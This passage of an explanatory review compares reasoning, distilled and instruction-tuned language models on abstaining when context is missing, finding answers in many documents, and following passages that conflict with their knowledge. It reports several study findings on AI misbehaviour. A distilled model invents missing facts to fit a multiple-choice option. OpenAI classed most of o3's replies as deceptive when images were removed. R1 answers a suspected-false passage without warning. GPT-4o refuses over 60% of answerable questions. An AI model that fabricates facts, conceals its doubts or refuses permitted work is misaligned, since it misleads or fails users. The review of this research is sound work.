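| QASPER | the full text of a computer science paper | the paper does not contain the answer | 0.71 |
| MuSiQue | text for a question that depends on several linked facts | the text does not support an answer | 0.83 |
| MediQ | a patient's details and a medical question | the researchers deleted the patient's details | 0.37 |

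One SQuAD 2.0 passage lists events at the University of Chicago in January, in May and over the summer. The question is what the university holds every February, and the prompt instructs the model to use only the passage. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly replied that the passage mentions no February event.

MediQ is more like a failed upload, because it keeps the question but removes the information about the patient. Models do much worse on it, and some of the leading models in the paper almost never abstain. This may be partly because MediQ is multiple-choice, and a list of options encourages guessing more than an open question does.

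Kirichenko and colleagues give the distilled models' results on individual datasets only in a chart, so there are no exact figures for how far abstention fell in each pair on these four. The best evidence from the pairs about missing context comes from four other datasets, which cover mathematics and science. The researchers created three of them by deleting the text before the final question in existing problems. The fourth, UMWP, contains mathematical word problems that its creators had altered to make them unanswerable. Abstention fell in both pairs on the mathematics and science datasets taken together, and in the Llama pair it fell on every one.

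One of the altered problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 metres above the ground and offers four speeds, but the facts needed to work this out have been deleted. In its trace, s1.1 identified the ladder's length as missing, then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres to find one that would produce a listed option. This strategy is reasonable in an exam, where every question has an answer, but bad for a user whose upload has failed, because the model invents the missing facts to make the question solvable.

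The distilled models were not generally worse at these subjects. On the answerable versions of the questions, s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The DeepSeek student was much more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the science questions and slightly less accurate on the two sets of open-ended word problems, where Llama scored above 97%.

### Does a longer trace reduce abstention?

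Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by interrupting s1.1's reasoning trace after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and making it answer. The weights stay the same, so any change comes from the trace. With a longer trace, s1.1 was more accurate on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, its recall stayed about the same on GSM8K-Abstain, a set of school word problems, and fell on UMWP.

The DeepSeek student behaved similarly on the harder multiple-choice sets, where its accuracy was better and its recall lower at higher token limits. The experiment was a weak test on the two sets of word problems, because the model often stopped by itself before 512 tokens and a higher limit made no difference.

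The result for o1 is mixed. OpenAI lets users set its "reasoning effort" to low, medium or high, and abstention recall changed as follows:

| Reasoning effort | GPQA (science) | GSM8K (word problems) | MMLU (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Effort makes almost no difference on two of the sets. On the science questions, medium effort is best and the other two settings are about equal, which doesn't support the idea that more reasoning either harms or helps abstention. OpenAI has not explained what the setting changes inside the model, so this table is weaker evidence than the experiments on open models.

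The researchers suggest that the reward used in training favours confident, definite answers. The DeepSeek student was trained without a reward, so it would have had to learn a preference for such answers from the examples it imitated.

### What each stage of training adds

The Tülu 3 checkpoints show how abstention changes during ordinary post-training. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by direct preference optimisation. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The average abstention recall at each point was:

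| Checkpoint | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Preference optimisation adds 0.10 at both sizes. Kirichenko and colleagues emphasise the loss in the last stage, but it averages only 0.01 to 0.02, far less than the losses of 0.20 and 0.28 in the matched pairs. Such a small loss is weak support for the claim that rewarding correct answers makes reasoning models overconfident.

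Although the averages do not show it, the 8B model's recall on questions with underspecified context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning and ended below the base model's. The researchers think this may be because open post-training datasets contain few prompts with missing context. A model trained on thousands of questions that are all answered learns to answer rather than decline. If the researchers are right, the failure can occur without training on long reasoning traces, and a distilled model trained on hundreds of thousands of solvable problems would be especially likely to show it.

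The improvement on other kinds of question may come partly from training on examples similar to the test questions. Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil, and AbstentionBench uses other CoCoNot examples as test questions.

These scores also give a rough estimate of the gain that FailSafeQA's distilled models missed by starting from base models. Meta's post-training raised average recall from 0.44 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.49 to 0.64 for the 70B model. A distilled model that started from the 8B base model and learned nothing about abstention would therefore score 0.22 below its instruction-tuned counterpart, even if distillation did no harm. Post-training helps less when context is missing, so 0.22 is probably too high for a grounding test.

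### A prompt that asks for abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It tells the model to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when there is insufficient evidence, and to ask for clarification when a question is unclear or contains a false assumption. For multiple-choice questions, it allows the model to choose an option only if there is enough information.

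The prompt raised recall for both instruction-tuned and distilled models, without much loss of precision. At least some of the distilled models' failures therefore come from default behaviour, since a model that could not recognise missing information at all would gain little from an instruction to report it. The researchers, however, expect that a prompt will not fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. Their experiment does not settle this, because the prompt describes most of the situations in the benchmark. A model could score higher by matching a question to one of those descriptions, and a real user's question might match none of them.

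### Detecting a defect and classifying it

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) started with questions that strong models could answer and then damaged them in controlled ways. It used 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with a single Wikipedia passage, and 100 from the GaRAGe dataset, each with ten passages, of which at most five are relevant and the rest are distractors.

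Language models then rewrote the question or the text according to one of 176 instructions. The instructions cover six types of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts cannot settle. For example, one original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The altered question refers only to "the company", and the altered passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, which makes the question ambiguous.

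Each type comes in three strengths. At low strength, a careful reader can still answer, so these questions can identify models that refuse too readily. At medium and high strength, the model should refuse. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote and checked the alterations, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. This produced 1,600 single-passage questions and 1,506 ten-passage questions. A human expert reviewed 180 from each set and accepted 93% of the single-passage questions and 88% of the ten-passage questions.

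The important difference from AbstentionBench is in the reply. The prompt tells the model either to answer or to give one of six refusal codes, such as the code for missing information. A refusal counts as correct only if the code matches the defect. The score, refusal accuracy, thus depends on two skills: detection, which is noticing that the question should not be answered, and classification, which is identifying why. If m is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers and k is the share of its refusals of such questions that have the right code, then

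refusal accuracy = (1 − m) × k.

On the single-passage set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions, but it chose the right code just 54.1% of the time. Its refusal accuracy is therefore about 0.957 × 0.541 = 0.52, even though it refused nearly everything it should have. (It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so its high detection rate owes a lot to caution.)

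Classification errors often matter little to a user. In some single-passage questions, the text had the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income. Models answered these questions only 6% of the time on average, but they chose the correct code in 8% of cases and the code for missing information in 82%. A reply that the document does not give the city's average income is well grounded, but RefusalBench marks it as wrong.

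### DeepSeek-R1's top score

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy on the single-passage set, at 73.0%. On the ten-passage set, Claude fell to 36.1% and DeepSeek-R1 ranked first with 47.4%. R1's ranking seems to conflict with its poor record on FailSafeQA, but there are several reasons to doubt that the two tests measure the same thing.

The codes may have helped R1 in the same way as the permitted answer "None" in the finance test by Hu and colleagues. Choosing among six codes also turns abstention into a problem with one correct answer, which is the kind of problem reasoning models are trained on. A model that would invent an answer when a user uploads an empty file might still do well when the prompt in effect asks it to identify what is wrong with the text. Running the same questions with and without the codes would show how much they help.

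Of the 1,056 questions in the ten-passage set that a model should refuse to answer, 589 have a false premise or a contradiction, and only 161 have missing information. So R1 could lead the ranking without being good at noticing that a fact is absent.

It is also unclear what the 47.4% is a percentage of. In an appendix, Muhamed and colleagues define refusal accuracy over all unanswerable questions, as in the formula above. A note on their chart for the ten-passage set instead defines it as choosing the correct category when refusing. Under the chart's definition, the score would be k alone and would not measure how often R1 refused. R1's role in writing and checking the questions is a smaller concern, because Claude 4 Sonnet had the same role and scored lower.

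RefusalBench is more informative about how models in general handle missing information. The prompt gave models a code for reporting that information was missing, but on average they still answered 11.5% of the questions they should have refused for this reason when given one passage, and 56.9% when given ten. A model can mistake a passage on the right subject for evidence even when it lacks the necessary fact, and ten passages offer more chances for that mistake. A company that supplies its model with search results is closer to the ten-passage case.

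In this test, allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Longer reasoning made s1.1 worse on UMWP, so the effect may depend on the model or on whether the prompt offers a way to refuse.

The type of training seems to matter more. The researchers compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation. Refusal accuracy rose at three of the four model sizes, including by 11.6 points at 7 billion parameters, and fell by 4 points at the smallest. The average gain is only 2.8 points, but it is in the same direction as the larger gain in the Tülu models. The DeepSeek distilled models that started from base models never had preference optimisation.

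RefusalBench includes none of those students. Its result for R1 shows that a reasoning model can compete with other leading models when the prompt sets out the ways to refuse, but doesn't contradict the drop Kirichenko and colleagues found in their matched pairs.

### Newer reasoning models

Later work supports the AbstentionBench result with more model pairs. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering, and four of the six pairs accounted for most of this difference. The gap in favour of answering was larger in the reasoning models, which the paper attributes to reasoning fine-tuning.

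The gap between accuracy and abstention recall also widens when a model gets better at answering, but this effect is small in AbstentionBench. The gap grows from 0.04 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 0.37 for s1.1, and only 0.05 of that increase comes from higher accuracy.

OpenAI used AbstentionBench in the system card, or safety report, for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. GPT-5's thinking version had a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the older o3. These figures may not be comparable with the 0.66 that Kirichenko and colleagues found for o1, since OpenAI gives few details of how it ran the test.

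In another test from the same report, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, as if an upload had failed. It classified 87% of o3's replies as deceptive, a category that includes answering as if the image were there, compared with 9% of replies from GPT-5's thinking version. While training GPT-5, OpenAI had removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not account for all of the improvement. But the improvement was far larger on missing images, which the training specifically covered, than on AbstentionBench's broader mix of questions.

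## Tests of finding an answer that the documents contain

Distilled models do much better when the documents contain the answer. In a July 2025 test with up to 80 documents per question, the four distilled models that scored low on grounding in FailSafeQA all beat the models DeepSeek trained them from. However, only one of those starting models was instruction-tuned. On simple look-up tasks, distilled models often do worse than instruction-tuned ones.

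### One answer among up to 80 documents

Wang, Li and Zeng (2025), in *Beyond Isolated Capabilities*, took questions from the Natural Questions dataset and supplied 10, 20, 30, 50 or 80 documents with each. One document contained the answer, and the others were distractors that a retrieval system had chosen for their similarity to the question. They tried the answer document at ten evenly spaced positions and averaged the results. They instructed the models to use only the supplied documents and warned that some might be irrelevant. They also asked the questions closed-book, with no documents supplied.

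The scores are exact match, the percentage of replies that match the reference answer:

| Model | Closed-book | 10 documents | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.16 | 54.87 | 53.34 | 51.26 | 49.48 | 47.13 |
| distilled | 22.61 | 62.91 | 57.86 | 55.05 | 52.01 | 49.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.19 | 68.14 | 61.41 | 55.67 | 52.21 | 48.15 |
| distilled | 30.65 | 70.52 | 66.41 | 63.04 | 62.26 | 61.44 |
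| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.20 | 73.62 | 67.21 | 65.10 | 57.99 | 55.50 |
| distilled | 40.70 | 73.42 | 69.89 | 68.39 | 65.28 | 64.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 67.42 | 83.37 | 80.08 | 76.78 | 73.28 | 71.51 |
| distilled | 56.13 | 83.41 | 82.51 | 79.56 | 77.41 | 76.32 |

With ten documents, the distilled and instruction-tuned models score almost the same in the Qwen 32B and Llama 70B pairs, but the distilled models take the lead as the number of distractors grows. When the number of documents rises from 10 to 80, Qwen2.5-14B's score falls by 20 points and its distilled version's by 9. In the Llama 8B pair, however, the distilled model's lead shrinks from 8 points to 2.

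Some of the improvement comes from finding answers in the middle of the input, where language models often miss information, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". With 50 documents, the starting models did best when the answer was near the beginning or the end, while its position affected the distilled models much less.

The traces suggest a reason. The distilled models go through the documents, note which ones concern the question and compare their details. For example, one question asked who wrote the first declaration of human rights. The 14B distilled model considered the ancient Cyrus Cylinder, the French declaration of 1789 and the Universal Declaration of 1948, and then named John Peters Humphrey, who wrote the first draft of the Universal Declaration. The model searched thoroughly but reasoned poorly, because it dismissed the 1789 declaration as "not the first" and then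 settled on one written more than 150 years later.

Telling an instruction-tuned model to reason step by step doesn't have the same effect. On average, it lowered accuracy with documents by 3 points for both Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and by 19 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Only Qwen2.5-14B improved, by 2 points. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on inputs of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and similarly found that reasoning before answering helped mainly the models trained to reason, while instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

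### Evidence that the gain comes from the documents

When a distilled model scores higher with documents, it is unlikely to be because it already knew more of the answers. In closed-book tests, the distilled model scores 8 to 11 points lower than its instruction-tuned counterpart in three of the pairs, and only half a point higher in the Qwen 32B pair. Without documents, the distilled Llama 70B model gets fewer answers right than its counterpart, but with 80 documents it gets more right, so it must be getting more from the documents.

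A rough calculation gives an idea of how much more. Suppose that a model always gives the answers it can recall, and finds a share d of the remaining answers in the documents. If m is its closed-book accuracy and o its accuracy with documents, then

o = m + (1 − m)d, so d = (o − m)/(1 − m).

With 80 documents, d is 0.13 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 0.46 for its distilled version. For the Qwen 14B pair, d is 0.16 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.44 for the distilled one. The assumption is too simple, because distractors can lead a model away from an answer it would have given without them. But a model that resists distractors better also makes better use of the documents.

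The lower closed-book scores don't necessarily mean that distillation erased knowledge. Exact match counts "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that abstains more often would also score lower. This explanation seems unlikely for the Llama 70B model, which abstained less on AbstentionBench after distillation.

*Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) found a similar contrast by switching thinking mode on and off. Thinking made a modest difference when models had no retrieved passages and a somewhat larger one when they did.

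### Limits of the multi-document test

Three of the four starting models are base models, so their results measure g(base + R) − g(base), the term missing from the FailSafeQA comparison. Part of this gain may come from the models learning to follow prompts. Llama-3.1-8B does much worse when told to reason step by step, which fits this explanation, since a base model may handle such instructions badly.

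Only the Llama 70B pair shows what distillation adds to an instruction-tuned model. The distilled model scores 4.81 points higher with 80 documents and 2.8 points higher on average, which may be within sampling error. Wang, Li and Zeng do not state how many questions they used, but all six closed-book scores for the three smaller pairs correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 199. If the 70B models answered about as many questions, the standard error of the 4.81-point gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4 points, depending on how often a model gets the same question right at some positions and wrong at others.

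The scoring may also favour the distilled models. The researchers prompted the models for a full answer, so "exact match" presumably means that the reference answer appears somewhere in the reply. They do not say whether they removed the reasoning traces before scoring. A trace that covers 80 documents can mention many possible answers, and may include the right one even if the final answer is wrong.

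The questions are also single-hop, meaning one document contains the whole answer. Every question has an answer in the documents, so the test never requires a model to decline to answer. The distilled models' good results are therefore consistent with their losses on abstention tests.

### Comparisons with instruction-tuned models

*LoongRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing instruction-tuned baselines. The paper tests its own training method and includes the distilled models for comparison. Five of the tests consist of questions about documents of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The paper also uses RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding the number that a long text assigns to a particular word.

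| Test | Qwen 7B, distilled | Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | Qwen 14B, distilled | Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.2 | 69.5 | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 53.3 | 50.5 | 87.0 | 60.5 |
| MuSiQue | 11.1 | 34.0 | 58.0 | 36.5 |
| NarrativeQA | 8.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 48.5 |
| QASPER | 42.5 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 18.9 | 92.3 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 4.4 | 89.5 | 82.0 | 92.5 |

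The 14B distilled model leads on all five question sets, with an average of 64.9 against 53.1. Most of its lead comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from different documents.

On RULER, the instruction-tuned model scores 8 points higher than the distilled model at 16,000 tokens and 10 points higher at 32,000. The gap is wider in the Llama 8B pair, where the distilled model scores 73.8 at 16,000 tokens and the instruction-tuned model scores 90.9. The 7B distilled model does badly on most of the tests, but DeepSeek trained it from a mathematics model that was probably trained on few long inputs.

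The prompts may account for some of the RULER gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models the beginning of the answer to complete, while the reasoning models had to fit a trace and an answer within 8,192 tokens. The results at 64,000 tokens and above are not comparable, because the researchers used YaRN, a method for extending input length, with the instruction-tuned Qwen models but not with the distilled ones.

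Long reasoning traces don't have to make a model worse at finding answers in documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to reason about documents, rewarding correct answers. The trained model averaged 74.2 on the five question sets and scored 95.4 on RULER at 16,000 tokens, beating the distilled and instruction-tuned 14B models on both measures.

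Prompting the instruction-tuned model to reason step by step before answering may remove much of the difference between it and the distilled model on some tests. On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, the instruction-tuned model scored 35.3 with this kind of prompt, and the distilled 14B model scored 36.2. In the multi-document study, however, a reasoning prompt did not help most of the starting models.

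*NoLiMa* (2025) tests the Llama 70B pair on questions that share almost no words with the sentence containing the answer. If that sentence mentions someone who lives beside the Eiffel Tower, for instance, the question might ask who has been to Paris. The scores on a harder subset, NoLiMa-Hard, were:

| Length of text | Distilled | Instruction-tuned, reasoning step by step | Instruction-tuned, answering directly |
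|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 99.9 | 97.1 | 98.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 91.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 75.5 | 51.2 | 37.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 49.4 | 31.8 | 16.7 |
| 32,000 tokens | 20.7 | 10.1 | 8.9 |

Even when both models reason, the distilled model leads by 18 to 24 points on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. This lead is stronger evidence for distillation than the 4.81-point gain with 80 documents. Distillation seems to help most when a model has to make an inference to recognise the answer. That helps to explain why the same pair was level on FailSafeQA's clean questions, most of which ask for information stated in the report.

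### Reasoning in general

CHASE-QA and the studies that switch thinking mode on and off do not isolate distillation, so they are evidence only about reasoning in general.

CHASE-QA has 671 questions whose answers are spread over several long documents, averaging 6,000 tokens in total. DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.2% and DeepSeek-V3 33.8%. The distilled models were trained on R1's outputs, so this comparison does not test them directly. V3 is also an imperfect control, because DeepSeek used distillation from R1 to train it, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, scored higher than both, at 63.2%. Many of R1's errors were incomplete answers.

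The study that ran CHASE-QA also tested R1 on a simple look-up task, with one invented fact placed in a text of 120,000 tokens. R1 found the fact in 95 of 100 cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro found it every time. R1 sometimes produced incoherent text instead of an answer. As with the distilled models on RULER, training a model to reason did not guarantee that it would look up facts well.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested position effects in newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one containing the answer was placed at one of five positions. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less with position when thinking mode was on. Without it, the gap between the best and worst positions was already small, at 2.1 points in English and 6.3 in Arabic, the language with the largest gap. The distractors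 were random documents from the same dataset, which are probably easier to rule out than the similar ones Wang, Li and Zeng used.

To see what thinking had fixed, Li, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with it:

- In 38.4% of cases, the model without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile documents that disagreed with one another.
- In 27.7%, it had not cited the most relevant document.
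- In 33.9%, the researchers could not identify the reason.

The first two categories fit the document-by-document comparison in the distilled models' traces. But the researchers classified only questions where thinking helped, so the percentages do not show how often thinking made an answer worse. In *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), which used legal documents containing broken-up words, thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 detect that content was absent but did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most conditions.

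The largest gains from thinking come on counting tasks. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered 1 to 20 short records, such as a city's score in an audit, through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. Ten of their twelve comparisons switched thinking on and off in the same model, and the other two used separate models. Thinking raised average accuracy in all twelve, by 28 to 63 points. Qwen3-14B improved from 35.5% to 98.6%.

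Shan, Hu and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model to find out why. Without thinking, the model spreads its attention over many records at once when it gives the total. With thinking, it lists the records in its trace, and its attention moves from one to the next. It then relies largely on the finished list instead of the document. After Qwen3-8B had written the list, its accuracy stayed at 97% when the researchers erased its internal representations of the original records, but fell to 1% when they erased those of the trace instead.

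A mistake in the list can therefore carry into the answer. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the chance of counting N records correctly is about (1 − γ)ᴺ. A failure rate of 2% per step would give 67% accuracy for 20 records. The researchers suggest that the failure rate increases with text length, which would explain why accuracy still falls when a long passage contains many records.

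Thinking can lower accuracy even on an easy task. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 without thinking and 14 times with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens, often while repeating itself. The researchers ran this test without YaRN. In a separate run with YaRN, thinking gave higher average accuracy at every length.

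Every passage in the counting study contained at least one record, so the models never had to report that there were none.

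## Tests in which the document contradicts what the model knows

Another way to test grounding is to give the model a passage that supports a false answer to a question it can probably answer correctly from memory, and check which answer it gives. Hardly any published tests compare a distilled model with its instruction-tuned counterpart this way. Most of the evidence comes from the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and from models with a thinking mode. It gives little support to the idea that reasoning makes a model more likely to answer from memory instead of from the passage.

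### How researchers create a conflict

The simplest method is to take a real passage and swap one name for another. Longpre and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that models answered from memory 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later had a language model write a fluent passage supporting a false answer, and models gave that answer 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap between the two results to the quality of the evidence. A swapped name may clash with the rest of its passage, while a passage written from scratch can be consistent throughout.

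Results also depend on the number of passages supplied. According to the survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), models readily follow a coherent false passage when it is the only evidence, but tend to answer from memory when a second passage supports what they remember. Scores from different conflict tests are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

One test set from 2024 that is still in use comes from *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025). It pairs about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions with long passages, written by a language model, that each support a wrong option. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage supports the answer that wood is magnetic. The prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but with one it gave the passage's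 answer only 47.5% of the time. People did so 95% of the time on a sample, so the passages were clear enough.

FaithEval also includes questions whose passages lack an answer or contradict each other. Asking ordinary chat models to explain their reasoning improved the scores on these questions. However, the prompt called for a brief answer followed by the explanation, so this did not test reasoning before answering.

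### Which answer is correct?

FaithEval counts "wood is magnetic" as the correct answer. *Context-DPO* (2024), which introduced ConFiQA, another widely used set of altered passages, also counts the answer given in the passage as correct. This scoring makes sense if the user wants to know what a document states. A lawyer who asks for a contract's notice period needs the one in that contract, even if nearly every other contract has a different one.

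The opposite view makes sense if the user wants the truth and the document is only a means of finding it. A search system may retrieve an outdated or false page, and a model that repeats it misleads the user. A model that scored 100% on FaithEval would fail completely by this standard. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to prioritise its internal knowledge whenever the context conflicts with it.

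In *Task Matters* (2025), the task determines whether a model should use the supplied passage or its own knowledge. The paper finds that models do worse when a task requires them to contradict what they know, and that false passages mislead them even when the task calls only for their own knowledge. In the latter case, a plausible false passage cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

When the prompt requires an answer from the document, the grounded answer is the one the document gives. If the prompt doesn't specify a source, the best reply usually gives the document's answer and mentions that it looks wrong. Most conflict tests only check which answer appears, so they give no credit for the warning.

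### R1 and V3 on false passages

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, published in April 2025, compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on 100 general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions. GPT-4o mini wrote a false passage and an irrelevant passage for each question.

| Passage | What the researchers counted | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | reply contains the true answer | 69% | 70% |
| False | reply contains the passage's false answer | 78% | 78% |
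| Irrelevant | model declines to answer | 93% | 94% |

The two models score about the same on all three. But with only 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference on false passages is about 11 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Both models scored higher on false passages than on correct ones, perhaps because the answers GPT-4o mini invented are stated more plainly than the true answers in the original Wikipedia passages.

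R1's traces show that it sometimes noticed when a passage was false. One passage placed the Arctic Circle at Oslo. R1 recalled that Oslo lies at about 60° north and the Arctic Circle at 66°33′, and suspected a mistake. It then reasoned that the question was about the passage and answered "Oslo", with no warning. FaithEval counts this reply as correct, but a user who saw only the final answer would not know that R1 had suspected a mistake.

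A second experiment used no instructions. R1 saw 32 example sentences labelled as positive or negative and then had to label a new one. When the example labels were correct, R1 was right 98% of the time. When the researchers reversed every label, only 6% of its answers matched the true label, so it almost always followed the reversed labels. The researchers did not run V3 on this task.

### Why R1 declined here but not in the finance test

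R1 declined to answer only 51% of the time when FailSafeQA gave it an irrelevant report. The prompt is one likely reason for the difference. In the Oslo example, R1 treated the passage as the required source, which suggests that the prompt required it to answer from the passage. FailSafeQA's prompt is unpublished and may have allowed R1 to use general knowledge.

Length is another difference, since missing information is harder to notice in a long annual report than in a short passage. But length cannot explain why R1 did even worse without the report, because those prompts were the shortest in the test.

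The type of question probably matters more. If a question asks where the Arctic Circle crosses Norway, an unrelated passage clearly lacks the answer. But some finance questions name no company, and another company's report may well contain a plausible answer. R1 could then fail by answering from the wrong report, which is a different mistake from inventing a figure.

The output limit may also have contributed. In the general-knowledge test, R1's responses averaged 199 tokens with a correct passage and 1,311 with an irrelevant one. If irrelevant reports lengthen the traces similarly, some replies would have reached FailSafeQA's 2,048-token limit before R1 could decline. The distilled models learned from similar traces, so the limit may explain more of their grounding gap than one would expect from their high scores on clean questions.

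Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. An easy first step would be to run the general-knowledge questions without an instruction to use the passage.

### Reasoning models on larger test sets

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) tested three reasoning models and three related non-reasoning models on larger sets. ConFiQA has 1,500 questions with altered passages, and a companion set asks the same questions with true passages. CNQ has 2,773 questions from Natural Questions with altered passages. The figures are the percentage of replies containing the passage's answer:

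| Model | True passages | ConFiQA | CNQ | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 70.2 | 60.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.2 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 45.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 76.7 | 38.7 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 42.7 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| o1 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 39.1 | 52.0 |

The reasoning model followed the altered passage more often in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is o1 on CNQ, where it scored 17 points below GPT-4o.

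Some of this advantage comes from being better at finding answers. Two-thirds of the ConFiQA questions require several steps, and the reasoning models also lead on true passages. But R1's lead over V3 grows from 4 points on true passages to 16 on altered ones, so R1 also seems more likely to follow a passage that contradicts its memory. Claude shows no such effect on ConFiQA, where thinking adds 4.5 points on true passages and 2.7 on altered ones, although it adds 11.4 on FaithEval.

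The same table includes Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but not the DeepSeek distilled models built from the same bases, so it lacks a direct comparison between the two kinds of training. A training experiment with edited scientific papers comes closer to that comparison. It measures evidence bypass, in which a model keeps its originally correct answer after the document has been edited to support a different one.

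The paper's training results suggest that imitation can be a poor way to teach grounding. The researchers created 10,000 short questions, half of them with counterfactual passages. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reproduce the answers improved its ConFiQA score from 61.0 to 69.8 but lowered its FaithEval score from 56.1 to 50.3. Reinforcement learning on the same questions, with the model reasoning before it answered, raised ConFiQA to 75.2 and FaithEval to 70.5, which shows that a model can learn to write a reasoning trace and still follow the passage. The imitation run does not reproduce reasoning distillation, because the answers it used contained no reasoning traces.

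Reasoning models compare less favourably on a different measure, the share of each response that the supplied text supports. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, gave models facts from Wikipedia and asked them to describe the topic. With true facts, o3 scored 50% and Qwen3 235B 55%, compared with 72% to 76% for four non-reasoning models. When the researchers made every fact false, the scores of o3 and Qwen3 fell by about 3 points each, while those of the non-reasoning models fell by between 3 and 11.

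The two reasoning models thus added more outside material whether or not the text was true. The prompt, "With this information, tell me about [Topic]", did not restrict them to the supplied text. The result is a reason to worry about using reasoning models to write summaries, but it is weak evidence that they reject documents that conflict with what they learned in training. The comparison also covers only 20 topics and mixes models from different families.

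### The same model with thinking on and off

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without thinking, along with R1, V3 and two other models. It used 200 questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a plausible false answer, such as the name of another real director for a question about who directed a film.

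The model saw each question under three conditions:

- The prompt told it to answer only from the document.
- The prompt told it to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.
- The conversation already contained its earlier answer, and the user then reported a source that disagreed.

With the document-only instruction, every model gave the document's answer 95% to 99% of the time, and none gave the true answer. Thinking made no practical difference because all the scores were close to 100%. GPT-4o, one of these models, followed only 47.5% of FaithEval's passages under a similar instruction. FaithEval's false claims, such as wood being magnetic, are harder to accept than a wrong film director, and its answer options include the true answer.

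Each model gave about 600 replies across the three conditions. Claude followed the false document 284 times without thinking and 262 times with thinking. Gemini followed it 286 times without thinking and 298 times with thinking. V3 followed it 259 times and R1 251 times. These differences are small and inconsistent, which agrees with the near tie between R1 and V3 in *Thoughtology*. The counts exclude replies that hedged or gave a third answer, which were common on obscure subjects.

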